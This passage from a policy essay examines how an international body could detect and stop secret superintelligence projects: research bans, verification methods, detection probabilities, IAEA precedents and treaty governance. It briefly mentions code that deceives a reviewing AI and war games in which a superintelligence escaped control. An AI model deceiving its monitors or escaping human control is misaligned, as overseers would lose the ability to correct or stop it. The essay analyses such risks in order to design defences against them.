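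The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves undeclared, 16 H100s, could already do runs large enough to benefit from most of the known improvements. The 3,360-fold gain applies to runs of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which such a cluster could complete in less than four weeks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a lasting shortage of compute might lead researchers to look for methods that suit small runs, as some academic laboratories do now.

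The evidence on both sides is limited. Gundlach and colleagues did not study improvements after 2023, and Ho points out that their experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Chip limits would probably make h longer, but nobody can say by how much.

### What a research ban would cover

Barnett expects governments to need some restrictions on research if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how countries could check that others were obeying them. The draft treaty distinguishes controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, from banned research. Scher uses "restricted research" for the banned part and leaves its exact boundary open. The likely candidates are:

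- work that makes general-purpose AI more capable
- methods that would undermine verification, such as distributed training
- possibly the design of better AI chips

The boundary between restricted and permitted research will be hard to draw. For example, better data filtering produced much of the gain that Patel and Han measured, but it is also routine work for anyone training a harmless medical model.

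Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government's secret project, a known company that generally obeys the law, and academics or small groups acting out of conviction. The paper lists 28 methods of verification or prevention, and the table groups them by what they can reveal.

| Methods | What they can show | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers; public orders from leaders to report violations | A secret project, through people who know about it | A project whose staff are loyal or afraid |
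| Intelligence on known suspects; searches for unknown ones | Hiring, chip rentals and suspicious communications | Research that needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
| Interviews; lie detection | Contradictions that justify a closer look | Practised liars, since polygraphs are unreliable |
| International search warrants and inspections | Notes, code and experiment records at a particular site | Sites that nobody suspects |
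| Sting operations | People willing to join a secret project or sell it chips | Projects that deal only with people they know |
| Resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; secured workplaces | What staff do at a declared laboratory | Work they do elsewhere |
| AI review of all code | New training methods in a laboratory's code | Code that the laboratory withholds or that deceives the reviewing AI |
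| Registration of research plans; review before publication; record-keeping; signed statements; staff education | Accidental violations and false declarations | A competent violator who lies consistently |
| Monitoring of chip-design software and chip factories | Whether new chips are improving in forbidden ways | Better algorithms for existing chips |
| Tests of finished models | An unexplained rise in capability | Its cause, and any model that the developer keeps secret |
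| Review of training code; review of training data | New methods or forbidden data in a monitored run | Training on hidden chips |
| Monitoring of what users ask models; classification of chip activity; chips that run only approved models | Restricted research on monitored chips | Disguised requests and hidden chips |
| Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting algorithms and data | Little directly, though they make secret projects harder | Methods and models that have already leaked |

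Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects, and neither depends on new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspections have a strong legal precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member country, with no right of refusal. However, no country has yet requested such an inspection.

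Reviewing training code could catch a group that develops a forbidden method on hidden chips and then tries to use it on a large monitored cluster. Inspectors could notice that the code contained an algorithm nobody had published or approved. They would miss the method if the group also had enough hidden chips for the final run.

A ban would also discourage people from doing the research. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers could advance the frontier, and guesses that a criminal ban would reduce total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would lengthen a halving time of 9 months to 7.5 years. But researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so losing nine-tenths of them would probably slow progress by less than nine-tenths. Tadepalli models this by setting the rate of progress proportional to research effort raised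 to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the same cut would lengthen the halving time to only about 28 months. A halving time of 4 years under a ban is therefore plausible, but a planner should not count on it.

These figures are based on the assumption that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do much of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any experts, so interviews and whistleblowers would reveal less. Progress might also speed up during a ban. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI research accelerates on its own in 49% of cases even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, though Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability.

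As one countermeasure, Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a permitted model's training data and rejecting any model that scores too well on tests of AI research. Scher concedes that no current test can establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

### Publishing methods or keeping them secret

Review before publication conflicts with a central part of Plan A. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI developers should publish basically everything about how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post about the plan, describes this openness as the main way countries would decide what to regulate. Independent scientists could also check a laboratory's safety claims.

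Plan A would slow the search for better algorithms, but any that researchers found would be public. A critic who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement thought somebody would probably publish a method efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic proposed restricting advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and having Chinese and American experts work in each other's laboratories. The United States has restricted knowledge of military radar and nuclear weapons for decades, so long-term secrecy is at least possible. The critic also argued that AI has advanced mainly because researchers published their ideas, as Google did with the transformer.

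Another reader asked what would happen after the two governments learned of such a method in secret. Each could run many superintelligences without the other noticing. The agreement would survive only if both were so worried about misalignment that they refused to use the method, even though each knew the other might be using it. The critic conceded that this would still be a terrible situation and valued secrecy mainly because it would cause a delay.

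The objection is serious, but publication would not solve the problem either, because it would give the method to everybody, including both governments. Everyone would at least know that the chip limits had stopped working. If the method were kept secret, one government might discover it and let the others go on trusting an inspection system that no longer protected them.

Secrecy also harms people who have no wish to build a superintelligence. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech is generally bad and would make the public worse at judging AI risks and companies' safety arguments. The team was open to stricter rules if governments were willing and somebody could find a way to limit the harm. Scher warns that governments could misuse research controls for political repression or surveillance, and that even well-meaning officials could damage permitted science.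 American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default. A similar rule for AI could make it illegal for a student to discuss an idea about training a model, although most such ideas are harmless mathematics or programming.

The case for secrecy is stronger in a handover than in Plan A. Plan A needs open research because it aims to solve alignment and then build a superintelligence, whereas the enforcement body would try to prevent one indefinitely. The body could still limit secrecy to methods that greatly reduce training compute, while publishing its rules, safety findings and reasons for refusing projects. Automated code review would help if inspectors learned only whether the code broke a rule. Secrecy would still only delay other developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that smaller developers eventually catch up with the leaders as long as some progress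 continues to reach the whole field.

### Models that anyone can already download

Secrecy rules cannot retrieve what companies have already released. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored leading downloadable models on a common index and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps are similar to the four-month average that Epoch AI found. The true lag may be longer, because the developers of closed models may have had stronger private models earlier.

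Governments could ban further releases of open models, but they could not recall the existing ones. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how many copies exist, and even a government that had deleted all of its copies could not prove this to the others.

A violator who starts from existing weights can need much less compute than one who trains a model from scratch. C0 in the halving formula is then only the compute for the remaining steps. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. If a company released a model that could do AI research by itself, inspectors would have to monitor almost every small cluster in the world. A ban on releasing weights would therefore have to start before models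 could do this research.

### How long chip limits could last

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a rival superintelligence, so any estimate of how long chip limits would work depends on assumptions. Suppose it would take either 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP with current methods, and that the violator has either 16 undeclared H100s or 1,000 that inspectors have failed to find. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, the 16 chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, and the 1,000 chips about 1.3 × 10^25. The table shows how long it would take for compute requirements to fall enough that a one-year run would be sufficient.

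| Halving time | 10^26 FLOP, 1,000 chips | 10^26 FLOP, 16 chips | 10^28 FLOP, 1,000 chips | 10^28 FLOP, 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 11 months | 2.7 years | 2.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 9 months | 2.2 years | 6.7 years | 7.2 years | 12 years |
| 4 years | 12 years | 36 years | 39 years | 62 years |

If research were unrestricted and progress continued at recent rates, the first two rows would apply, and chip limits alone would last between one and twelve years. With the newest estimate of the halving time and the lower compute requirement, they would last about two to seven years.

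The limits could fail sooner. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design, and another change like the transformer could use up several years of the margin at once. So could a leak of the departing superintelligence's own methods. But a shortage of chips would also slow research. A commenter on Plan A thought that severe limits on the supply of compute could gain 15–30 years in many scenarios, even if nobody tried to stop algorithmic progress. If the rival needed 10^26 FLOP and had 16 chips, that estimate would imply a halving time of about 20 to 40 months, two to four times as long as Tadepalli's estimate. Progress that slow is possible, but an enforcement body that relied on it would be taking a big risk.

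The bottom row shows that successful research restrictions might extend the protection to decades, provided they kept the halving time near 4 years and no violator had an AI able to do the research. A handover that relied on hardware controls alone would probably fail within a decade, so the research restrictions would have to be in place from the start.

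## Detecting and stopping a violation in time

Finding a forbidden project achieves nothing if its builders finish before anybody stops them. The breakout time is the time they need, from starting work to having a system that nobody can stop any longer. An enforcement body can prevent a rival superintelligence only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Inspectors have to find convincing evidence, governments have to agree on a response, and somebody has to carry it out. A body that does two of these quickly can still fail to stop a violation in time if the third is slow.

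The breakout time depends mainly on how many chips the violator has. Suppose training a rival would take 10^26 FLOP, which is only a guess. That would take 1,000 H100s nearly eight years, 10,000 of them nine and a half months, and a million only three days. Inspectors would therefore have years to find a hidden project with a few thousand chips, but if a government openly takes over its own declared data centres, everyone else may have only days to respond. Preparation would add some time in both cases.

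Scher and colleagues point out that methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. They also discuss a stricter treaty that would dismantle existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can still use today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough. But keeping the chips leaves much less time to respond to a violation, and no improvement in inspection could add a decade of warning.

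### The arithmetic of detection

If inspectors have a chance p of finding a project in any one month, their chance of finding it within n months is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors had a 10% chance of detecting a project each month, they would catch a six-month project 47% of the time and a 24-month project 92% of the time. Chip limits that only slow a violator down are therefore useful, because they give inspectors more time to detect the project.

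However, if deciding and acting together take r months, a project must be found in its first n − r months to be stopped in time. The table gives the chance of finding it that early, again assuming a 10% chance of detection each month.

| Breakout time | Instant response | Three-month response | Six-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 47% | 27% | 0% |
| 12 months | 72% | 61% | 47% |
| 24 months | 92% | 89% | 85% |

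Slow government responses matter most when the project is short. If governments take three months to respond, inspectors who want to stop 95% of projects would need a monthly detection rate of 13% for 24-month projects and 63% for six-month ones. They probably can't achieve a 63% rate for hidden sites.

The formula is correct only if inspectors have the same chance of detecting a project every month, whatever happened in earlier months. But a project that has survived for a year is probably well hidden. Suppose half of all projects are in places where inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting them each month, and the other half are in places where inspectors have no chance. The average at the start is still 10%, but inspectors would catch only about 50% of the 24-month projects. A war or diplomatic quarrel can also keep inspectors out for many months in a row, and a violator can wait for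 one before starting. Some projects become easier to detect over time, since a project that keeps hiring people and buying chips leaves more evidence as it grows.

Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much can escape notice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, less than half the central estimate. Inspectors under a treaty would have more powers than the officials enforcing today's export controls, but a project with 1,000 chips would need only one in 660 of the chips estimated to have been smuggled.

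The enforcement body would also have no end date, so small yearly risks would add up. If the chance of somebody building a rival undetected is 1% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 95%. If there is one serious attempt every ten years, a 1% yearly risk means that about one attempt in ten succeeds, and a 0.1% risk means that about one in a hundred does.

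This calculation also wrongly treats the years as independent. Better training methods would raise the risk from one year to the next unless research restrictions held. Discovering one project might lead other governments to start their own in case the treaty collapsed, although catching the violator quickly and punishing it severely could deter them.

### Nuclear inspection as a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar timing problem for decades. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the kind that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium.

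The Agency's timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly follow the time it would take to turn each material into bomb parts. But the Agency estimates that plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form would take only 7–10 days, so a violator could make the parts between two monthly checks.

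An AI treaty could copy this approach by using the training threshold as its significant quantity and setting inspection intervals by the size of each cluster. Its numbers would have a much weaker basis, though. Physicists know fairly well how much plutonium a bomb needs, and that amount changes little from year to year, whereas the compute needed for a superintelligence is unknown and keeps falling.

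### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect the material it declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to look elsewhere. They found a secret programme that had been running for about a decade and employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors had regularly visited to check the declared reactors.

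Detection failed in Iraq because inspectors looked only where the government told them to. They had almost no chance of finding undeclared work, however long they looked. Iraq also came close to exploiting the interval between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel, which inspectors checked about every six months. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after a senior Iraqi official defected.

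The main reform was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it declare much more of their nuclear activity, including research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 after doing so for some years.

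A secret data centre would be harder to recognise than Iraq's uranium plants, because it looks like a lawful data centre and leaves no telltale particles for inspectors to collect. But its supplies would be easier to cut off, because hardly anyone can make advanced AI chips, whereas Iraq could make much of its own equipment.

The IAEA detected North Korea's violation in 1992, when it analysed samples from the Yongbyon nuclear site and found that the government had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its reactor and the IAEA monitored the freeze, but the deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras, expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal again.

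The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council the following month, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. By then, governments had known for three years and nine months that the inspectors were gone. The Council imposed its first major sanctions five days after the test. Faster detection would not have helped, because governments failed to decide on a response and carry it out. China did not want North Korea to collapse, and an attack would have put Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, at terrible risk.

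The world has since lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea, partly because other countries can deter it from using its weapons. It may not be possible to deter a superintelligence, so if the Security Council waited for the equivalent of a nuclear test, it would probably act too late. The countries best able to build a superintelligence, the United States and China, are also much harder to coerce than North Korea was.

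### Iran after the bombing

When governments do use force, they can disrupt inspections, as happened in Iran. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) cites the IAEA's figure for Iran's stockpile, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have been unable to since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By November 2026, they had missed about 17 monthly checks.

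The attack destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not said what happened to the highly enriched uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. A second war began in February 2026, and in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

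Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Before the war, detection had worked at Iran's declared sites, where the IAEA could state the size of the uranium stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. Two governments then decided and acted quickly, without the Agency. Their attack set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but afterwards inspectors could no longer account for the uranium Iran already had. An enforcement body that used force against an AI project could likewise destroy some of the project's equipment but know less about where the rest was.

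Getting inspectors back into Iran has proved difficult. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the Agency to keep its findings confidential. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, called access "Iran's legal obligation" in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but the Agency cannot enforce this obligation itself. Governments might object in the same way to AI inspectors, because an enemy could use their reports to choose which data centres to bomb, and to whistleblower rewards, which are among the best ways to find secret projects.

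Chips that survived an attack would be less of a lasting problem than enriched uranium, because they wear out and need a lot of electricity. Model weights are a worse problem, because a developer can save a partly trained model at regular intervals and keep copies in several countries. Destroying the data centre may then only interrupt the run, since anyone with a copy could continue training on other chips. Inspectors could not measure missing copies by weight or detect them by radiation, as they can with uranium.

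### Escalation under the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues begins with export controls on chips and the equipment for making them, aimed mainly at countries that have not joined. If somebody is still found to be working towards superintelligence, members start with diplomacy and standard penalties such as economic sanctions and visa bans. They could then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, which could range from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre.

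The early steps suit a violator that still lacks chips. A country that needs another 50,000 may give up if nobody will sell them and its banks lose access to foreign markets. Sanctions would probably come too late against a country that already has 100,000, because it would finish the example 10^26 FLOP run in a month. The body would then have to skip the slow steps. Members should agree beforehand on when it may do so, since they are unlikely to agree during a crisis.

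Scher and colleagues try to speed up decisions by giving an Executive Council control of the treaty. The council would start with only the United States and China, though other powerful countries could join. Two governments can agree faster than the 35 on the IAEA's board, but the council is much less useful if one of the two is the suspect. For this reason, the treaty lets each government gather its own evidence and judge it without the other's approval.

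They also admit that world leaders might respond to a suspected secret project by abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves. A leader who believed that a rival was two years from success and that sanctions would fail might see this as the safer choice. A weak response to the first violation could therefore do more harm than the violation itself.

### Placing data centres within a rival's reach

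Plan A includes a faster response, which its planners call mutually assured compute destruction. Each government would be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo explains why in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The governments would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so a race that resumed later would go much faster. In his example, a country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month from it in 2033.

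Kokotajlo suggests two ways of doing this, preferably together. Engineers could design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival government. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China its own in Canada, where the rival's troops could reach them easily. If the troops came, the staff would presumably destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands, which would have the same effect. He thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing on data centres outside Washington.

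The host countries might object, although Kokotajlo expects some to volunteer for the money and influence. A bigger problem is that governments might not carry out the threat. The researcher Tom Davidson has pointed out that the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A government under nuclear attack has every reason to retaliate, but one that destroys a rival's compute can expect to lose its own in return, along with a large part of its economy. A violator might bet that no government would accept that loss.

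Kokotajlo wants the consequences of destroying data centres to be severe, so that nobody does it over a tariff, and expects governments to accept them if they are frightened enough. He concedes that governments might not be that frightened. In one scenario he describes, a new American president supports AI development and companies say they have found a safe way to build superintelligence. Other governments have doubts but are not certain enough to wreck the world economy. The United States goes ahead, and the others don't intervene, hoping that it turns out well.

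Davidson would instead let algorithms improve during the slowdown but stop compute from growing, so that anyone who broke the deal would first have to build more data centres. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but prefers his own version because algorithms, unlike chips, cannot be destroyed once they exist. Restricting both algorithms and compute would be better for a handover. Plan A needs a lot of compute for alignment research and economic growth, but an enforcement body has less reason to let data centres multiply.

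### A secret project under a power station

Plan A also describes how a government might cheat in secret. In its main example, the Chinese Communist Party builds a data centre under a hydroelectric power station. Plan A works out how much power the project would need, how smuggled chips would get there and how fast its research would go. It estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies. A secret project could gather at most the remaining 1%, and the open projects would stay ahead of it.

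The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that the secret project in that scenario would both stay undetected and progress fast enough, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. In the interview, Kokotajlo argues that anyone who still fears small projects should worry even more about the present race. If somebody with a tiny share of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, he reasons, companies with the rest could probably do it within a few months.

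This is a good argument for Plan A over a race, but much less reassuring about a handover. Under Plan A, a secret project has to be faster than the open ones, whose speed the governments can adjust. After a handover, nobody would be working openly towards superintelligence, so a secret project would not need to be fast. Kokotajlo himself says that a small amount of compute could achieve a lot over decades, and he raises the same worry about a complete shutdown of AI development.

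Suppose progress is proportional to compute. Work that takes all the world's chips a month would then take 1% of them a little over eight years. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project each month, they will almost certainly find it before it finishes, but if the monthly chance is 1%, they have only a 63% chance of doing so. Plan A can work with mediocre detection because it also has a lead. The enforcement body would have only detection and whatever research restrictions it could maintain.

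A risk just under 10% may also be acceptable once, in a plan that lasts about a decade. A government that tried every ten years for half a century, with a 10% chance of success each time, would have about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

Critics of verification plans object that evidence of a violation stops nobody unless someone acts on it. A sensor can show that a data centre used more power than its log explains, but an official has to decide whether this is a bookkeeping error or a training run. The official may be afraid of starting a crisis, or too close to the company. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a serious weakness, and his greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. His example is a project that looks like harmless alignment research, where perhaps only an expert would recognise that it is actually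 training a superintelligence.

His team's war games support the objection. In about 100 exercises, participants played governments and companies during the development of advanced AI. The United States and China fairly often agreed on a radical shutdown, but usually too late, after a superintelligence had escaped control. The players were not real leaders, and the team wrote the starting scenarios, so the games are weak evidence about how often governments would fail, though the pattern does match what happened with North Korea.

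Live monitoring would help with part of the problem. Kokotajlo contrasts it with monthly audits, which would give a company a month between visits to do as it liked. Plan A would publish research logs in real time, so that rival companies and governments could raise the alarm at once. An enforcement body that kept dangerous methods secret could not publish everything, but it could send the logs to inspectors from several countries and let any one of them demand a pause.

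Making it easier to raise the alarm will also produce more false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 sites look suspicious and five of them contain forbidden projects. A remote survey that flags 90% of the real projects and 5% of the innocent sites would flag about 4.5 real projects and 50 innocent sites, so only about 8% of the flagged sites would contain forbidden projects. Inspectors then visit all the flagged sites, recognising 90% of the real projects and wrongly accusing 1% of the innocent sites. About 89% of their accusations would be correct. That is accurate enough to justify switching off some computers, but if every accused site were bombed, about one raid in nine would hit an innocent target.

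A mistaken accusation contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American government said that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March the IAEA told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of this, and the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. The inspectors had been right, but they could not stop a powerful government that had already made up its mind. A similar error between nuclear-armed countries could kill more people than most of the violations the treaty was meant to prevent.

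The enforcement body should therefore match the severity of its response to the strength of its evidence. This is easier for AI than for nuclear weapons, because switching off a chip is cheap and reversible. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. If they last four years, an unnecessary one-week pause costs the owner about $1.5 million in wasted hardware, plus any lost business. The body could order such pauses on fairly weak evidence, compensate the owner when it was wrong, and use force only if someone refused both the pause and an inspection.

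### Stopping dangerous work on demand

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about three days in a declared data centre with 10,000 chips. To stop it, inspectors need live records, technical staff on duty at all hours, and the authority to order a pause before they have proved a violation. Three days is too short for a court or council to review the order first, but it can do so afterwards.

The order also has to work if the owner ignores it. Chips that need a new permission code every day would shut down within a day if the codes stopped, and nobody would have to enter the building. If the governments issuing the codes disagreed, the chips would stay off, so whoever wanted the work to continue would have to get them to agree. The codes would also give those governments enormous power over the economy, so they would need strict rules on who could withhold one. Older chips without this feature would need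 a cruder method, such as cutting off the electricity.

To inspect hidden sites, the body would need the right to enter any suspected building at short notice and trained teams that could get there that quickly. Members should agree in advance that refusing entry counts as a violation and brings specific penalties after a fixed number of days. Otherwise each refusal would begin a new negotiation, as it has in Iran. Once a team had stopped a project, it would have to secure the weights, look for copies, question the staff and watch for them to start again elsewhere. Regular exercises would show how long all this takes, which the body must know to set its inspection intervals.

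None of these powers would stop a nuclear-armed government that expelled the inspectors, found a way around the codes and put all its data centres to work. Other countries could hardly invade it, so their only option would be to make sure in advance that it had too few chips to finish a training run quickly. For a run of 10^26 FLOP to take at least six months, the country could control no more than about 16,000 H100s. Smugglers alone may have brought 40 times that number into China by the end of 2025.

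## Keeping the human enforcers accountable

An enforcement body that could pause any data centre, enter any suspected building and withhold the codes that keep chips running would have enormous power over the world economy. If nobody could check how it used that power, it would dominate people in Pettit's sense, even if it acted only against real violations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their draft treaty, such as monitoring training runs and tracking researchers, for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is riskier, because one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer their treaty to a race. In a handover, though, the alternative is a friendly superintelligence that stays on guard, so the human institution has to be accountable enough to justify the switch.

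Officials are accountable if the people subject to their power can find out what they do, demand reasons, overturn their decisions and remove them. These checks take time, and a forbidden training run on 10,000 declared chips takes only about three days. But most decisions are less urgent than stopping such a run. A few people could be allowed to order a temporary pause, while choosing a director or rewriting the treaty could require wide agreement.

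### Two draft constitutions

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council sets policy, and a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General does the daily work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets nearly the same limits on chips and training but spreads power much more widely.

| Decision | Council of two (Scher and colleagues) | Council of fifteen (the book's treaty) |
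|---|---|---|
| Council members | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Appointing or recalling the director | Both governments must agree | Two-thirds majority |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Both governments must agree | Simple majority |
| Changing training thresholds | The director proposes; either government can veto | Simple majority, after 24 hours of seeking consensus |
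| Amending the treaty | Both governments must agree | Any member state can block |
| Paying for the body | Council members | All member states |
| Role of other states | Debate by invitation; a review conference every three years | One vote each in a conference that meets at least once a year |

With a council of two, either government can keep a biased director in office by refusing a recall, or leave the post empty by rejecting every candidate. With fifteen members, removal takes ten votes, so six governments can protect a director. Both drafts set a four-year term that the council can renew once, which gives a director a reason to please the council before the first term ends. A single, longer term would avoid this, though a poor director might then stay longer. Requiring wider agreement on appointments would hardly slow enforcement if a deputy took over automatically whenever the post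 was empty.

Both drafts also let the director immediately change the training thresholds, the limit on undeclared clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This is a good way to combine speed with control, but the treaty should bar the director from reissuing a lapsed change. In the council of two, a single veto could end a badly needed change.

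Amendments can be much slower. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member governments. If each of 193 governments had an independent 1% chance of objecting to an amendment, and any one of them could block it, about 86% of amendments would fail. This veto would protect small countries from having the treaty rewritten against them, but it would also make mistakes very hard to correct. The council of fifteen could reduce this problem, since it could still lower the training thresholds by majority vote as methods improved.

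### Appeals and the audit of surveillance

A government that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council judges the case and can require extra monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Once the council orders an inspection, the suspected country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Following every step could take up to six days, plus the time the council needs to decide, and a large forbidden training run could be over by then. Governments may also request an inspection immediately, and in urgent cases they should.

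A bigger weakness is that the council sets policy, chooses the director and then hears complaints about both. Scher and colleagues base their draft's dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages members to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, but their draft names no outside court. The procedure is also open only to governments, so if officials banned a researcher's project by mistake, the researcher would need their own government to take up the case.

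An independent tribunal could review each pause after it began, and the pause could lapse unless the tribunal confirmed it within, say, two weeks. The review would not delay any pause, and the body could compensate owners for mistaken ones. The judges would need clearance to see secret evidence. Nobody can undo the destruction of chips, so the body should wait for the tribunal's ruling before destroying them whenever switching them off would remove the immediate danger.

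Surveillance needs a separate check, because people may never learn that officials have been watching them and so cannot appeal. The draft requires inspectors to report only what is relevant to the treaty, and it lets a researcher's home government oversee interviews. But under the draft, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it collects, unfiltered. This stops the technical body from hiding a violation, but it gives two intelligence services a lot of information about other countries' companies and scientists.

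An auditor could examine the record of who looked up whom, and why. If 1% of searches were improper, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one improper search. Such audits would not slow the body's work, since they happen afterwards, but they would add another group of people who know its secrets. They would also do little good if the director or the council chose the auditor.

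### States outside the founding group

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members outside the council can recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. These members must still put their larger clusters under inspection. To leave, a country must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Other countries may still use force against it afterwards if they have credible evidence that it is working towards a superintelligence.

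Scher and colleagues argue that the small council reflects where power over AI lies and can adapt the agreement quickly. The need for speed is a persuasive reason to let it decide on inspections and thresholds, but a much weaker one for budgets, appointments and amendments. A compromise would leave urgent decisions to a small council and let a conference of all members elect the judges and the auditor and approve amendments by a two-thirds majority. The United States and China might resist, but places vital to the chip supply, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, would have bargaining power.

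### If the two leading states collude or fall out

The technical body may exempt activities that the director considers safe, including training runs above the 10^24 limit, unless a council member vetoes the exemption. Since the American and Chinese governments together choose the director, they could approve a huge run of their own without breaking any rule. They could also amend any rule that blocked them. A whistleblower could take evidence to another member government, but that government would have to bring its complaint to the same council. Other countries could stop supplying chips, but existing chips would keep working for years.

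One safeguard with fairly small drawbacks would be to require several other governments to approve every exemption above the limit and to send their own inspectors. Exemptions are rarely urgent, so the delay would do little harm.

If the two governments fell out, no new training run that needs approval could lawfully start, because inspectors from both countries have to sign. That would be safe, but inspections of suspected sites also need both governments' agreement, so there is a danger that either could veto an inspection of itself. Either could also block a finding that it had misused force. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies.

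The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better default. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. An AI treaty with a similar rule would let inspections continue during a deadlock. A government could still turn inspectors away, but it would be openly breaking the treaty instead of casting a lawful vote.

### Rost's six tests

The choice between these designs depends partly on what makes authority legitimate. Rost draws six tests from political theory and AI safety research and applies them first to existing institutions, then to a superintelligence with a narrow mandate.

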